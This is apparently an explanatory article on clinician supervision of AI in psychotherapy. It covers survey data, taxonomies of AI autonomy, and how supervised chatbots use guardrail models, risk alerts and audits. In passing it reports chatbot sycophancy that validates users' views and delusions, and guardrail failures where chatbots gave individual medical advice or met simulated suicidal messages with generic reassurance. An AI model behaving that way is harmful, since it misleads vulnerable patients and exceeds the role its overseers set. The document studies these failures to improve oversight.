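# Assistive and Autonomous AI in Mental Health Care: Clinician Supervision and the Positions of Professional Bodies

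## Psychotherapy, its supervision, and where AI has entered

Clinicians and patients use artificial intelligence (AI) in mental health care for tasks ranging from drafting a therapist's notes to holding the kind of conversation a therapist would. Assistive AI sends its output to a clinician, who decides what, if anything, reaches the patient. Autonomous AI carries out therapeutic work with a patient without a clinician deciding each step. Most associations that represent clinicians accept assistive tools, oppose replacing clinicians, and want a licensed professional to stay responsible for any system in between. The idea that clinicians should supervise software draws on the much older practice of experienced therapists supervising trainees.

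### Therapy and the licence to practise it

Psychotherapy is the treatment of mental disorder or distress through structured conversation with a trained person, typically in weekly sessions of a little under an hour. In cognitive behavioural therapy, patient and therapist identify the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going, and the patient tries alternatives between sessions. Psychodynamic therapists look instead for patterns that recur in the patient's relationships, including the one with the therapist. Therapists also do a lot of other work, including assessing and diagnosing patients, judging the risk of suicide, planning treatment, keeping records, writing to schools and negotiating with insurers.

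In the United States, each state licenses the professionals who provide psychotherapy, including psychologists, counsellors, clinical social workers and psychiatrists (who are physicians and can prescribe drugs). Applicants must earn a graduate degree, complete a period of supervised practice and pass an examination. Once licensed, they can use a protected title and diagnose and treat patients without a supervisor. According to the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), licensed providers work under a code of ethics, must report potential harm to self or others, usually have to continue their education, and answer to state boards. A board can suspend or withdraw a licence. Rules differ in other countries. British law, for example, reserves the title "clinical psychologist" for registered practitioners but lets anyone use the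 title "psychotherapist".

The working relationship between patient and clinician is called the therapeutic alliance. In the standard account, which the psychologist Edward Bordin gave in 1979, the two people agree on the goals of treatment and the tasks meant to achieve them, and they form a bond. The American Psychological Association calls a strong alliance one of the most reliable predictors of successful treatment. This does not show that the alliance causes improvement, since a patient who is getting better has reason to think well of the therapist, but it explains why clinicians care so much about who or what the patient is talking to. Some studies suggest that users can form a "digital therapeutic alliance" with software. The association regards such a relationship as one-sided and asks for more research. Bordin's definition does not quite settle whether it counts as an alliance,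 because a person can accept a program's goals and exercises and rate the bond highly on a questionnaire without anyone on the other side having agreed to anything.

### How clinicians supervise trainees

Trainee therapists treat patients under a licensed clinician's supervision before they are licensed themselves. American states often require around 3,000 hours of this practice from counsellors and clinical social workers. Supervisor and trainee usually meet each week to discuss the trainee's cases, and the supervisor reads the trainee's notes. The supervisor may also listen to recordings or watch sessions live, because trainees can't report what they failed to notice. The supervisor can change the treatment plan, step in when a patient is in danger, and refuse to certify a trainee who is not fit to practise alone. Patients should know about the arrangement and agree to it.

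A supervisor answers to the licensing board, and often in court, for the care a trainee gives under supervision. Supervisors also check trainees' work less closely over time. A supervisor who reviewed every session in the first month may hear only about the difficult cases a year later.

Much of a psychotherapy trainee's supervision takes place after the session. A supervisor may not learn what a trainee said until days later, which is tolerable because the trainee is trained to recognise an emergency and phone for help. The arrangement therefore depends on the trainee's judgement about what to bring to the supervisor and when. If software takes the trainee's place, something else has to replace that judgement, such as an automatic alert or a clinician who reads every message. A chatbot can also hold thousands of conversations at once, whereas a trainee sees a limited number of patients in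 a week. A trainee can apply a supervisor's correction to the next patient, but a clinician who corrects a chatbot's message changes only that message unless the developer has built a way to feed the correction back.

### Scripted and generative chatbots

How much there is to supervise depends on the kind of chatbot. Scripted (or rules-based) chatbots date back to ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published in 1966. It imitated a therapist by turning key words in the user's sentence into a question. In a typical modern version, people write the messages in advance and the program chooses among them, based on a menu choice or an estimate of what the user means. The program may misidentify the meaning and give an irrelevant reply, but a clinician can read the whole script before any patient does. A generative chatbot uses a large language model, a network trained on vast quantities of text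 to predict what comes next. It composes a reply by computing a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers use further training, written instructions and filters to make some replies likelier and block others, but these don't fix the wording, so the same question can get different answers at different times. A generative chatbot can therefore respond on subjects that no scriptwriter foresaw, but it can also give patients replies that no one has checked.

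Some of the sentences a model generates are false, and developers and clinicians call them "hallucinations" when the model presents invented information as fact. The American Psychological Association warns that many generative chatbots also validate whatever view the user expresses, a tendency known as sycophancy, whereas clinicians train to challenge patients as well as support them. Mitch Prinstein, the association's senior science adviser, said in Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* that "therapy naturally involves gentle friction."

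### Three classes of product

Regulators classify these products mainly by what their makers claim they do, and much less by how the programs work or how people use them.

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT are not presented as treatment. The American Psychological Association puts Character.AI, which people use for companionship and entertainment, in the same group. People also turn to these products for mental health, and the association finds that this use has little or no evidence base, expert input or monitoring after release.

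Wellness apps address stress or emotional well-being, but their makers avoid medical claims, which keeps the apps outside the rules for medical devices. The association's examples include Woebot, which its maker presented as rules-based, and Sonia, which uses generative AI. The category also includes mindfulness apps and symptom trackers with no AI.

A product can count as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disorder. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such devices and requires evidence of safety and effectiveness for many of them before sale. In 2024, for example, the FDA cleared Rejoyn, a prescription app for depression, for use alongside antidepressants.

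When a user types a sentence about suicide into any of these products, the protections around the reply depend on how the maker markets the product. The American Psychological Association urges policymakers to close this gap between how products are meant to be used and how people actually use them. It advises the public to treat chatbots and wellness apps as a possible supplement to care from a qualified provider, never as a substitute.

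### What clinicians use AI for

The best evidence on psychologists' use of AI comes from the American Psychological Association's yearly Practitioner Pulse Survey, described in *Survey reveals rapid adoption of AI tools in mental health care* (Petrova, 2025). The association randomly selected 30,000 names from a list of more than 126,000 licensed psychologists and received 1,742 completed questionnaires. In 2025, 56% of respondents reported using AI tools, up from 29% in 2024. Nearly three in ten used them at least monthly, compared with about one in ten a year earlier.

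Most of that use is clerical. More than half of the users had help with emails and other materials, and about a third generated content or summarised clinical notes. KPBS (2025), a public radio station in San Diego, described a psychologist who has AI draft templates for her letters to schools and paediatricians, then edits each letter herself. Other practitioners use AI to prepare homework for patients, or use AI "scribes" to help document sessions. Only 8% of users in the survey used AI to help with diagnosis, and 5% used a chatbot to interact directly with patients. Because these percentages cover only AI users, the 5% is roughly fifty people in the whole sample.

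The response rate was 6.6%. Although the survey used random selection, psychologists interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. The increase from 29% to 56% is too large for that alone to explain, but the 2025 sample also had the highest share of early-career psychologists in the survey's history, which may have contributed.

Of all respondents, users and non-users alike, 92% had some concern about AI in their field, including data breaches (67%), unanticipated social harms (64%), bias (63%) and inaccurate output (60%). The National Register of Health Service Psychologists' *Artificial Intelligence in Psychological Practice* (2025) covers 528 psychologists surveyed in October 2025. Those who used AI to save administrative time estimated that they saved an average of 3.89 hours a week. The survey also gives some basis for the concern about data, since 13.3% of active users had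 entered protected health information, the legal term for identifiable patient data, into AI tools. This is not always a breach, because American privacy law permits it if the vendor has signed the required agreement, but that exception does not cover a psychologist who pastes a patient's history into an ordinary consumer chatbot.

The American Psychiatric Association, a separate body from the psychologists' association, surveyed more than 2,000 practising members in the United States and Canada between 10 January and 1 February 2026. Its *How AI is Being Used in Psychiatry* (2026) reports that 20% use AI for clinical note-taking and 12% for administrative tasks, while 40% have not used it in their practice. The press release, *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026), gives 26% and 16% for the same two uses. The association corrected its data on practice use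 in June 2026, so the lower figures are the ones to cite. The association also states that most psychiatrists do not use AI in their practice today, so the 40% figure does not show that the other 60% use it. The two statements may rest on different questions.

Physicians as a whole appear to use AI more than psychiatrists do. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 physicians in almost exactly the same weeks as the psychiatrists' survey. Over 80% used AI professionally, double the share in 2023. (American medical associations prefer the term "augmented intelligence" for AI because it stresses support for clinicians.) The gap may partly reflect differences in what each survey counted, since nearly 40% of the physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, which was not among the psychiatrists' published categories.

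Use of generative AI among Swedish psychologists falls somewhere in the same range. *Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master's Students* (Vernmark and Andersson, 2026) analysed 1,077 responses from January and February 2026 and found that 30.5% of those who answered the question used generative AI at work daily or weekly, mostly to look things up and check facts. More than a third had never used it at work. The sample includes students and interns, so the results are not directly comparable with the American surveys of licensed practitioners.

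### What clinicians expect of AI in treatment

The American Psychiatric Association reported that 40% of the psychiatrists considered AI-assisted therapy and treatment riskier than traditional strategies, 38% thought it would make professionals more effective, and 23% were uncertain. This split is hard to interpret because a treatment can be riskier and also make the clinician more effective, and because one respondent could take "AI-assisted" to mean a note-taking program and another a chatbot. Opinion also varied by condition. Majorities expected AI to be useful in treating anxiety (59%), depression (54%) and addiction (51%), but 59% expected it not to be useful for eating disorders. The psychiatrists were much less divided on training and regulation, with 80% very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI and 77% wanting the FDA to clear AI therapy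 apps.

Half of the psychiatrists predicted that AI would worsen mental health in society at large. In a poll of more than 770 counsellors, run as part of the same project with NBC's New York newsroom, nearly 71% expected a decline, according to the American Counseling Association's *New Survey Reveals Professional Counselors Concerns About Consumers Use of AI* (2026). The counsellors had answered an open invitation to give their opinions to journalists and could skip any of the 35 questions, so the result represents the profession less reliably than a random sample would.

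### Patients who bring chatbots to therapy

Patients have started using AI without waiting for their clinicians to decide about it. Between 9 and 26 April 2026, the American Psychological Association surveyed psychologists about their patients' use of chatbots, and 1,242 replied. epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026) reports that all of them held doctorates and saw patients, and that the response rate was 6.3%. Scientific American reported that 77% of respondents had patients who were using AI. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports that 39% had talked with patients who used AI to diagnose themselves, 35% had patients who treated it as an additional mental health professional, and 22% had patients who sought friendship from it.

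These figures and the ones that follow are percentages of psychologists, so a psychologist with one such patient counts the same as one with twenty. The survey cannot show what share of patients use chatbots or are harmed by them. Among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 15% said that patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions, and 36% saw some dependency. In the same group, 68% had patients who felt supported or validated, and 41% had patients who used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills.

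The psychologists' views were more mixed than the associations' warnings might suggest. While 97% thought that chatbots may inadvertently reinforce negative behaviour or delusional beliefs, 54% were comfortable with some patients using them, and 40% were optimistic that chatbots will be able to help when no professional is available. Professionals are in short supply. Petrova noted that nearly half of psychologists in the 2025 practitioner survey had no openings for new patients.

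Lack of clinical oversight is among British practitioners' main concerns about AI. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reports on a British Psychological Society poll of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists, 88% of whom raised this concern. The rise in the title is based on what this small group noticed among their own patients over twelve months.

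These surveys do not cover people who use a chatbot and have no clinician. Only surveys of the public do, and their estimates differ. In a 2025 George Mason University survey cited by Scientific American, 54% of people had used AI to manage stress, anxiety or mental health needs. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reported nearly a third, even though the study counted only adults who already used generative AI, among whom one would expect a higher share. Differences in samples and in what counts as mental health support probably explain much of the gap. Almost half of the generative AI users with severe psychological distress in Gawel's report turned to these tools for help.

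## What "assistive" and "autonomous" mean in therapy

An AI system is assistive if a clinician decides what reaches the patient and autonomous if not, however sophisticated the software is. For example, a powerful language model that drafts a psychologist's letters is assistive, while a simple script that guides a patient through a breathing exercise with no clinician involved is autonomous.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make the same distinction for AI agents in general, systems that pursue a goal through a series of their own actions, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They argue that developers can deliberately choose how autonomous an agent is, whatever its capability, and they name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. These levels are harder to apply to therapy because it has two users. A patient who works through a worry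 with a chatbot might count as a collaborator, while the therapist who can read the transcript afterwards is at most an observer.

Neither "assistive" nor "autonomous" fits a program that reminds patients of appointments, because it writes to them directly but does no therapeutic work. "Autonomous" also describes both a chatbot that a therapist watches live and one that no clinician ever checks. Several groups have therefore proposed schemes with stages in between. These schemes use different criteria, so they can classify the same product quite differently.

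### A continuum modelled on self-driving cars

In 2024 Stade and colleagues proposed a continuum of three stages for AI in therapy, assistive, collaborative and fully autonomous, and compared each to a kind of car. An assistive car brakes in an emergency or warns that it is drifting out of its lane, but it can't drive itself. A collaborative car steers and keeps its distance while the driver watches and takes over when necessary. A fully autonomous car needs no human oversight.

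Their worked example is cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, a structured treatment in which patients keep a sleep diary and, for a time, restrict the hours they spend in bed. At the assistive stage, a language model chats with the patient to collect the past week's diary before an ordinary session. At the collaborative stage, it summarises the diary, writes a rationale for restricting sleep and drafts a schedule, which the therapist checks and adapts before discussing them with the patient. At the last stage, the model delivers the whole treatment. They expected structured treatments like this one to move through these stages sooner than flexible ones, and they left open whether full automation is a proper goal.

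The continuum sorts systems by how much of the therapy the software takes over, on the assumption that oversight shrinks as that share grows, but this doesn't always hold. The diary-collecting model is "assistive" even though it talks to the patient. The collaborative stage includes both a therapist who edits each message before sending it and a chatbot that delivers a structured treatment while a clinician monitors the conversation and can step in. With the chatbot, unlike with the therapist, a patient may receive hundreds of sentences that no clinician has read.

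An outside speaker brought the comparison with driving to the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee on 6 November 2025, presenting the levels of autonomy for self-driving vehicles. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee agreed that a common taxonomy of a device's impact and autonomy would be an important first step in reducing risk.

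Schuster (2026), in *AI Agents Are Coming*, objects to the comparison with self-driving cars. At level 3 of the car industry's SAE J3016 standard, the car drives itself under certain conditions and the human must be ready to take over. At level 4, the driver becomes a passenger. Schuster argues that patients can't become passengers, because therapy works only if they engage with it, and that a better therapeutic agent would make its user more active. The information differs too. A self-driving car may take in a terabyte of sensor data an hour and has to react within milliseconds. An hour of conversation is far less than a gigabyte, but its meaning is ambiguous and depends on what the patient has hinted at or said weeks before.

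Schuster also notes that applying the standard literally has an awkward consequence. A Waymo taxi counts as level 4 even though remote operators take over in ambiguous situations. By that logic, internet-based therapy with a little human guidance on demand arguably reached level 4 some time ago, even though most such programs are rather static.

These objections apply mainly to using cars to predict how therapy software will develop or to decide what it should aim for. The comparison has a different weakness as a model of supervision. In an ordinary car, the driver monitors the machine while watching the road, and is the one hurt if it fails. In therapy, the clinician monitors the software, usually from somewhere else, and the patient is the one harmed. A taxi with a remote operator is therefore a closer parallel.

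### Utah's four categories

*A Framework for Automation in Psychotherapy* (Imel, Creed and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems by which part of the work the machine does. The University of Utah's *How far can automation and AI support psychotherapy?* summarises the framework's four categories. Category A covers scripted chatbots. Category B systems review therapists' sessions and give ratings or feedback. Category C systems suggest interventions or phrasing to a human therapist, who delivers the care. Category D systems generate their own replies and treat the patient directly, "possibly with supervision".

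Categories B and C can look similar in use. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Therabot Is In* says that a Category B system can give feedback during the session, in time for the therapist to adjust, and that a Category C system may prompt the therapist to show more empathy or to ask about something the client has just said. The difference is that Category B assesses what the therapist has done, while Category C suggests what to do next.

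Contact with the patient does not rise from Category A to Category D, although the university describes the categories as levels along a continuum. Software in A and D converses with patients, while software in B and C advises therapists. A and D differ in who wrote the words. Supervision has little effect on how a system is classified, since a chatbot that a clinician monitors live and one that no clinician ever sees both fit the description of Category D. However, the paper's abstract lists systems that humans "supervise" among the collaborative ones, so a closely supervised chatbot could arguably belong in the middle of the scheme.

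The categories are useful to anyone buying or using these products because, as the university points out, even health systems often don't know which technology they have. Vivek Srikumar, a computer scientist and co-author, says that the same questions about risk, consent and responsibility come up at every level but carry different weight. He also asks why anyone would deploy the riskiest version when lighter ones, such as note-taking programs, already help. Zac Imel, the lead author, favours using models for evaluation and training, where they can support therapists without coming close to replacing them. Services rarely have people evaluate sessions because the work is slow and laborious. Imel co-founded Lyssn, a Seattle company that develops AI quality-improvement programs for behavioural health services. He therefore has a commercial interest in the view that Category B is a good place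 to start, though that is no reason to reject the categories.

### Five levels of capability

Schuster ranks systems by what they can do, especially how long they can keep a treatment coherent. A level 1 system answers exam-style questions about therapy. A level 2 system can hold a coherent conversation for one session and apply a single technique, such as cognitive restructuring, in which a patient examines a distressing thought and looks for a more accurate one. A level 3 system works over several weeks. It can retain details, such as the patient's usual Wednesday run with a partner, relate one exercise to the next and form a basic account of the case. A level 4 system could conduct most of a standard treatment over several months and call for help when it is unsure. Schuster regards a level 5 system, which could treat almost anyone, as purely hypothetical with current technology.

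The levels differ in how much human oversight they involve. A therapist structures and oversees the use of a level 2 tool. Level 3 systems require continuous oversight, stop fairly often at signs of ambiguity or risk, and are unsuitable for complex cases. At level 4, a therapist steps in occasionally for crises, ethical problems and atypical patients, and the system can't make high-stakes decisions. Human supervision could in theory end at level 5.

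These statements describe how much oversight a system needs, which may differ from how much it gets. A company can release a chatbot with level 2 abilities to the public with no therapist involved, and the chatbot remains at level 2. Schuster acknowledges that developers can give computationally simple systems a lot of autonomy with patients, and that such systems may still have some clinical effect.

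Schuster also treats technical function and clinical effectiveness as separate axes, so progress on one does not imply progress on the other. A system might carry out every technique correctly and still help patients less than a therapist would, because outcomes also depend on the alliance and on the patient's motivation and expectations. The main evidence comes from an older technology, internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy. Versions without a therapist have at times produced poorer outcomes than face-to-face treatment, and Schuster's default assumption is that therapist-guided formats will stay more effective for the foreseeable future. More recent research suggests that the gap between guided and unguided programs varies more than people once thought. Neither body of research shows how a generative chatbot would perform, so the distinction between function and effectiveness is better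 supported than any forecast of how a future system will do on either.

Schuster finds the three-stage continuum broadly compatible with the five levels but too coarse and too dependent on the driving metaphor. The five levels are themselves only a conceptual proposal, and many of the psychological benchmarks Schuster would use to place systems on them have not yet been peer reviewed.

### A taxonomy for billing

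The American Medical Association (AMA) devised its scheme for Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes American physicians use to report their services. An appendix to the codes, *CPT Appendix S*, classifies clinical software as assistive, augmentative or autonomous. The editorial panel revised the appendix in May 2026. In the current text, the category depends on the software's output and the role of that output in care.

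Assistive software supplies clinically relevant data without turning it into a score or classification, and a physician or other qualified professional has to interpret it. Augmentative software produces a new measure, such as a risk score, that is more than a sum or average of its inputs. Its developer should show that the measure is equivalent to one already in clinical use or, if none exists, that it affects how clinicians manage patients. Autonomous software interprets the data by itself and reaches a clinically meaningful conclusion.

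The AMA divides autonomous software into three levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or a specific treatment, and a clinician must judge whether to accept the recommendation. At Level II, the clinician has a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it happens, for example after an alert. At Level III, the software starts the action, which continues unless a clinician intervenes.

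Level I in the AMA's appendix includes some software that would count as assistive in psychotherapy. If a program reads a patient's questionnaire answers, derives a measure of severity and recommends a particular treatment, the AMA would call it autonomous even though nothing happens until the clinician agrees. It is assistive in the sense used here because the clinician decides what happens. The AMA's classification depends on whether the software interprets data by itself, whereas the schemes for psychotherapy depend mostly on whether it treats anyone by itself.

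The difference reflects the products the AMA had in mind. Its earlier text, *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* (2025), classified software by the work "the machine" performed for the physician and gave retinal imaging as its example of an autonomous service. The AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that the panel has now accepted 43 codes under the taxonomy, in cardiology, oncology, ophthalmology, insulin dosing and other fields. In most of these fields, the software turns an image or a measurement into a finding. A therapy conversation doesn't produce a single finding, so the categories suit risk scores and treatment recommendations better than they suit chatbots.

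### Four questions inside one word

The schemes disagree mainly because "autonomy" covers four separate questions: who speaks to the patient, who decides on treatment, when a clinician reviews the work, and who is accountable for the result. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review of robots in clinical care, similarly argues that a single label would hide important differences. It recommends that developers report separately what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work can proceed without continuous human input, and who sets goals, approves risky actions, overrides the system and remains accountable. Chatbots have no physical abilities to report, so for therapy it makes more sense to leave out the robot category and list each human role separately.

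A hypothetical example from the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) illustrates the difference between conducting a conversation with a patient and deciding on the treatment. The agency asked its advisers to imagine a patient with major depression who has repeatedly refused therapy but is willing to try a chatbot. A clinician makes the diagnosis and prescribes the chatbot, and the patient uses it alone at home. The FDA then varied the scenario so that people with no diagnosis could get the chatbot without a prescription and it would diagnose and treat depression by itself. The agency described the device as acting autonomously only in the second version, although the patient's conversations might read much the same in both. By November 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of them for mental health.

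The usual phrase for a clinician's involvement, "human in the loop", doesn't reliably indicate when the clinician checks the output. Strictly, it means that a person must approve an output before it takes effect. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) uses it in roughly that sense, for an expert who reviews every output, and uses "human on the loop" when the system acts by itself and people monitor it. Schuster, however, applies "human in the loop" to level 4, where therapists intervene only occasionally, and the three-stage continuum applies it to the whole collaborative stage, including monitored chatbots. The FDA contrasts it with an autonomous system and uses it for a clinician's involvement in either delivering or monitoring the treatment. A company could therefore truthfully claim a human in the loop under one of these usages but not another.

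Professionals and regulators also differ on who is responsible for outcomes, which is a separate question from legal liability. The Australian Psychological Society's *Using AI in psychological practice* holds psychologists solely responsible for all outcomes. At an earlier meeting in November 2024, the FDA's advisers preferred to share responsibility for overseeing generative AI devices among regulators, manufacturers, health systems and clinicians. The two groups had different products in mind, since the psychologists' guidance deals largely with tools that a practitioner chooses and operates.

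The table applies the four questions to five cases. The last column gives the person or company that patients and colleagues would ordinarily hold responsible, which is not always the one a court would hold liable.

| Case | Who speaks to the patient | Who decides on treatment | When a clinician looks | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note-taking tool that suggests next steps | Clinician | Clinician, with prompts from software | Before anything reaches the patient | Clinician |
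| Chatbot that a therapist assigns between sessions | Software | Therapist sets the plan; software chooses each reply | At once after an alert; otherwise later or never | Therapist and company |
| Chatbot whose transcripts a clinician reads a week later | Software | Software, until the clinician's review | A week afterwards | Company and reviewing clinician |
| Therapist who sends AI-drafted replies unread | Software, under the therapist's name | Software in practice | Never | Therapist |
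| Scripted bot with no clinician | Scriptwriters, through software | Rules fixed in advance | Before release, if at all | Company |

### Hard cases

Note-taking tools are the standard example of assistive AI, but Gemma Sharp, who led the work on the Australian Psychological Society's AI guidelines, says that some AI scribes now suggest "next steps" for a client. She worries that clinicians may rely on the suggestions, which can narrow their thinking and "give false authority to generic suggestions". Such a tool remains assistive as long as the clinician actually makes the decision. On the three-stage continuum, however, drafting notes is assistive and suggesting treatment options is collaborative, so a software update can move a product up a stage without the clinician choosing the change. If the tool also derives a measure from the session and recommends a specific intervention based on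 it, the AMA's Level I could apply as well. The tool fits Category C in Utah's scheme.

Grow Therapy, an American company with a network of more than 25,000 licensed clinicians, runs a chatbot for patients to use between sessions. Scult and colleagues, three of whom work for the company, report that patients had 352,649 conversations with it over about ten months. Therapists can read their patients' conversations, receive an alert when the software detects a serious safety concern, and can switch the chatbot off for one or all of their patients. After a safety pause, the therapist decides whether to restore the patient's access. The developers instructed the chatbot not to diagnose, recommend medication, adjust treatment plans, guide patients through trauma or handle crises. But no clinician approves its replies before patients read them, and the company's clinical reviewers read only a subset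 afterwards.

Whether this chatbot is autonomous depends on what counts as therapeutic work. The company calls it a coach and describes its techniques as skill practice and reflection, "not treatment delivery". The company illustrated its automated scoring with a mock conversation in which a coach asks a perfectionist student what getting a B would mean about her. The evaluator labelled this cognitive restructuring but still scored the coach "Good" for staying within its role, partly because it referred the student to her therapist for deeper work. Schuster lists the same technique among the therapeutic skills that define level 2. A therapist who asked that question in a session would call it therapy, so it seems to be therapeutic work when software asks it too. The chatbot is autonomous in conversation under the definition used here, with a human on the loop, while the therapist keeps control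 of the treatment plan. It would be collaborative on the three-stage continuum and in Category D under Utah's scheme.

Suppose a chatbot sends no alerts, but a clinician reads its full transcripts every week. Supervisors follow a trainee's cases in a similar way, but the chatbot lacks a trainee's judgement in an emergency. The clinician can change what happens next week but can't take back anything the patient has already read. The review is more complete than the Grow Therapy chatbot's but slower, and no single scale of autonomy can show both differences. An alert is better for a patient in immediate danger, provided that the software detects the danger. Reading every transcript is more likely to reveal a problem that never triggers an alert, such as a chatbot that gradually comes to agree with everything a patient says about her husband. The three-stage continuum requires a clinician who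 can step into the conversation, so it would probably class this arrangement as fully autonomous. In Utah's scheme it is another Category D system with supervision.

A therapist who sends AI-drafted replies without reading them presents a different difficulty. On paper the system is assistive, since every draft goes to a clinician who may edit or reject it. In practice no clinician decides anything, and the patient receives software's words under a therapist's name. The definition of assistive AI requires an actual decision, so this use is autonomous whatever the product's label says. Stade and colleagues foresaw the problem when they warned that busy therapists may fail to check drafts, especially if employers give them more patients because AI is helping. Sharp mentions a similar temptation for tired clinicians to copy and paste. None of the four schemes has a place for it, because they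 classify systems and what goes wrong here is the clinician's conduct. The same software, on the same day, can be assistive for one therapist and autonomous for the colleague next door. (Clinicians who do read the drafts may still accept poor ones, a tendency known as automation bias.)

The schemes disagree most about the scripted bot with no clinician. It does therapeutic work alone, so it is autonomous, and the logic of the three-stage continuum would put it at the far end, although that continuum was written for language models. Utah's scheme puts it in Category A, at the opposite end from the AI therapist. Schuster's levels would place it near the bottom for capability. A clinic that banned "autonomous AI" would have to decide whether the ban covered this bot, even if a clinician had approved every line of its script. It would also have to decide about a scribe that recommends treatments,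 which its psychologists would call assistive but which might not count as assistive under the AMA's appendix.

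## How clinician-supervised systems are built

Suppose a therapist gives a patient with depression access to a generative chatbot between sessions. Late one night, the patient types, "I don't see the point in any of this." She may mean her therapy homework, or she may be thinking about suicide. A supervised system has to reply within seconds and pass the message to a clinician if necessary. What happens next depends largely on earlier decisions about who could use the chatbot, what it could discuss and who would monitor the conversations.

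### One message, from enrolment to audit

Enrolment rules determine who can message a chatbot, and some developers exclude the people most likely to disclose suicidal thoughts. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found that five excluded people with suicidal thoughts. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at Spring Health, an American mental health company, that also excluded people with serious mental illness and anyone already in psychotherapy. Exclusion protects these people during a trial, but it leaves clinicians with little evidence about the patients they worry about most.

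Screening can't control what people bring up later. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google chatbot that takes medical histories and suggests possible diagnoses, on patients with urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. The study excluded mental health complaints, but one patient who had booked for another reason wanted to discuss a mental health problem and left the study partway through the chat.

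In some systems, a clinician is involved only at enrolment. Clinicians prescribe Rejoyn, an app for depression, and patients then use it largely without clinical monitoring, according to *Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care*. The article accepts this arrangement for validated programs with a fixed protocol. For open-ended generative chatbots, it recommends that a clinician stay responsible for the patient and for any consequential decision, but not necessarily supervise every tool directly.

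Once the patient is enrolled, the chatbot works within limits that its developers set, often through written instructions given to the model along with the conversation. Licensed clinical psychologists wrote these instructions for Grow Therapy's coaching chatbot, and the software retrieves extra guidance when a patient raises a subject such as substance use. Instructions alone can fail, and Olisaeloka and colleagues cite HopeBot as an example. It used structured prompts to administer a depression questionnaire, but when testers sent it simulated suicidal messages, it gave generic reassurance and did not direct them to emergency care.

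A second model can help to enforce the limits. Google built g-AMIE, a version of AMIE that may not give patients individual medical advice. A separate "guardrail" model checks each draft reply for a diagnosis or recommendation and revises it if necessary, up to three times. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested the system with actors playing patients, and raters still found individual advice in 10% of consultations. Primary care physicians given the same instructions broke them in 28%. Even at the lower rate, a service with thousands of chats a week would have hundreds of lapses.

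The chatbot may also have access to the therapist's treatment plan. If the plan is for the patient to get out of the house more, the chatbot can ask about the walk she intended to take that afternoon. HIT Consultant (2026), a trade publication, describes a chatbot called Sage that closely follows the clinician's care plan, leaves diagnosis and care decisions to the clinical team, and lets the supervising provider see every exchange. These are claims about a product from Jimini, a young company that had just raised more than $25 million from investors. A plan can also go out of date, so a reply that follows it could be wrong for a patient who has got worse since her therapist wrote it.

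The software then composes a reply. Developers who want tight control give the language model only part of this work. In the review by Olisaeloka and colleagues, the most fully described checks are those in a generative version of Woebot. The software first classifies the patient's message to filter out inappropriate requests. It then searches a curated library for an answer and passes the result to a language model with safety instructions. Further classifiers check the model's text for hate, sexual violence and self-harm before the patient sees it. Despite these checks, the developers recorded four instances of undesired behaviour in a trial, including a message that endorsed being hungover after drinking. Another system in the review bypasses the language model when it detects a high-risk topic and sends a rule-based reply that points to crisis lines.

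Grow Therapy runs two models in parallel, one to write the reply and another to check the patient's message for danger. The second model looks for suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychotic symptoms, violence from a partner and medical emergencies. It takes context into account, whereas a filter that searched for words such as "suicide" would miss "I don't see the point in any of this".

The software's response depends on the level of concern. At lower levels, Grow Therapy's coach checks in with the patient, for example by asking whether she feels safe at home, and suggests sources of support. At higher levels, such as active suicidal thoughts, it pauses the conversation, displays crisis resources including the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, and notifies the therapist through an online portal. The Tuesday-night message would probably call for a check-in first. If the patient's answer then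 triggers an alert, her therapist may not see it until morning, and until then the crisis line is the only human help the system offers her.

Interrupting the conversation also has drawbacks. *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification* reports on the design of a chatbot for psychiatric patients with depression in Hong Kong. Clinicians there regarded automatic safety overrides as non-negotiable but objected that existing systems switch abruptly to crisis resources, when a therapist might judge it better to keep talking with the patient about their distress. A patient who is cut off just as she confides in the chatbot may also be less open the next time.

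A supervising clinician must be able to judge a case quickly. Vedadi and colleagues designed g-AMIE's review screen, the "clinician cockpit", after interviewing ten outpatient physicians. The patient's main complaint appears at the top, with the full transcript on the left, a structured clinical note in the middle and a draft message to the patient on the right. The physician can edit the note and the draft, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. Grow Therapy's screen has no draft to approve because the patient has already received the reply.

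The last stage is audit, when staff check what the system did and whether its safeguards worked, but it is often missing. Only two of the 21 studies in the review by Olisaeloka and colleagues reported a formal process for monitoring adverse events, and none defined "adverse event". Most reported no human monitoring while people were using the chatbot.

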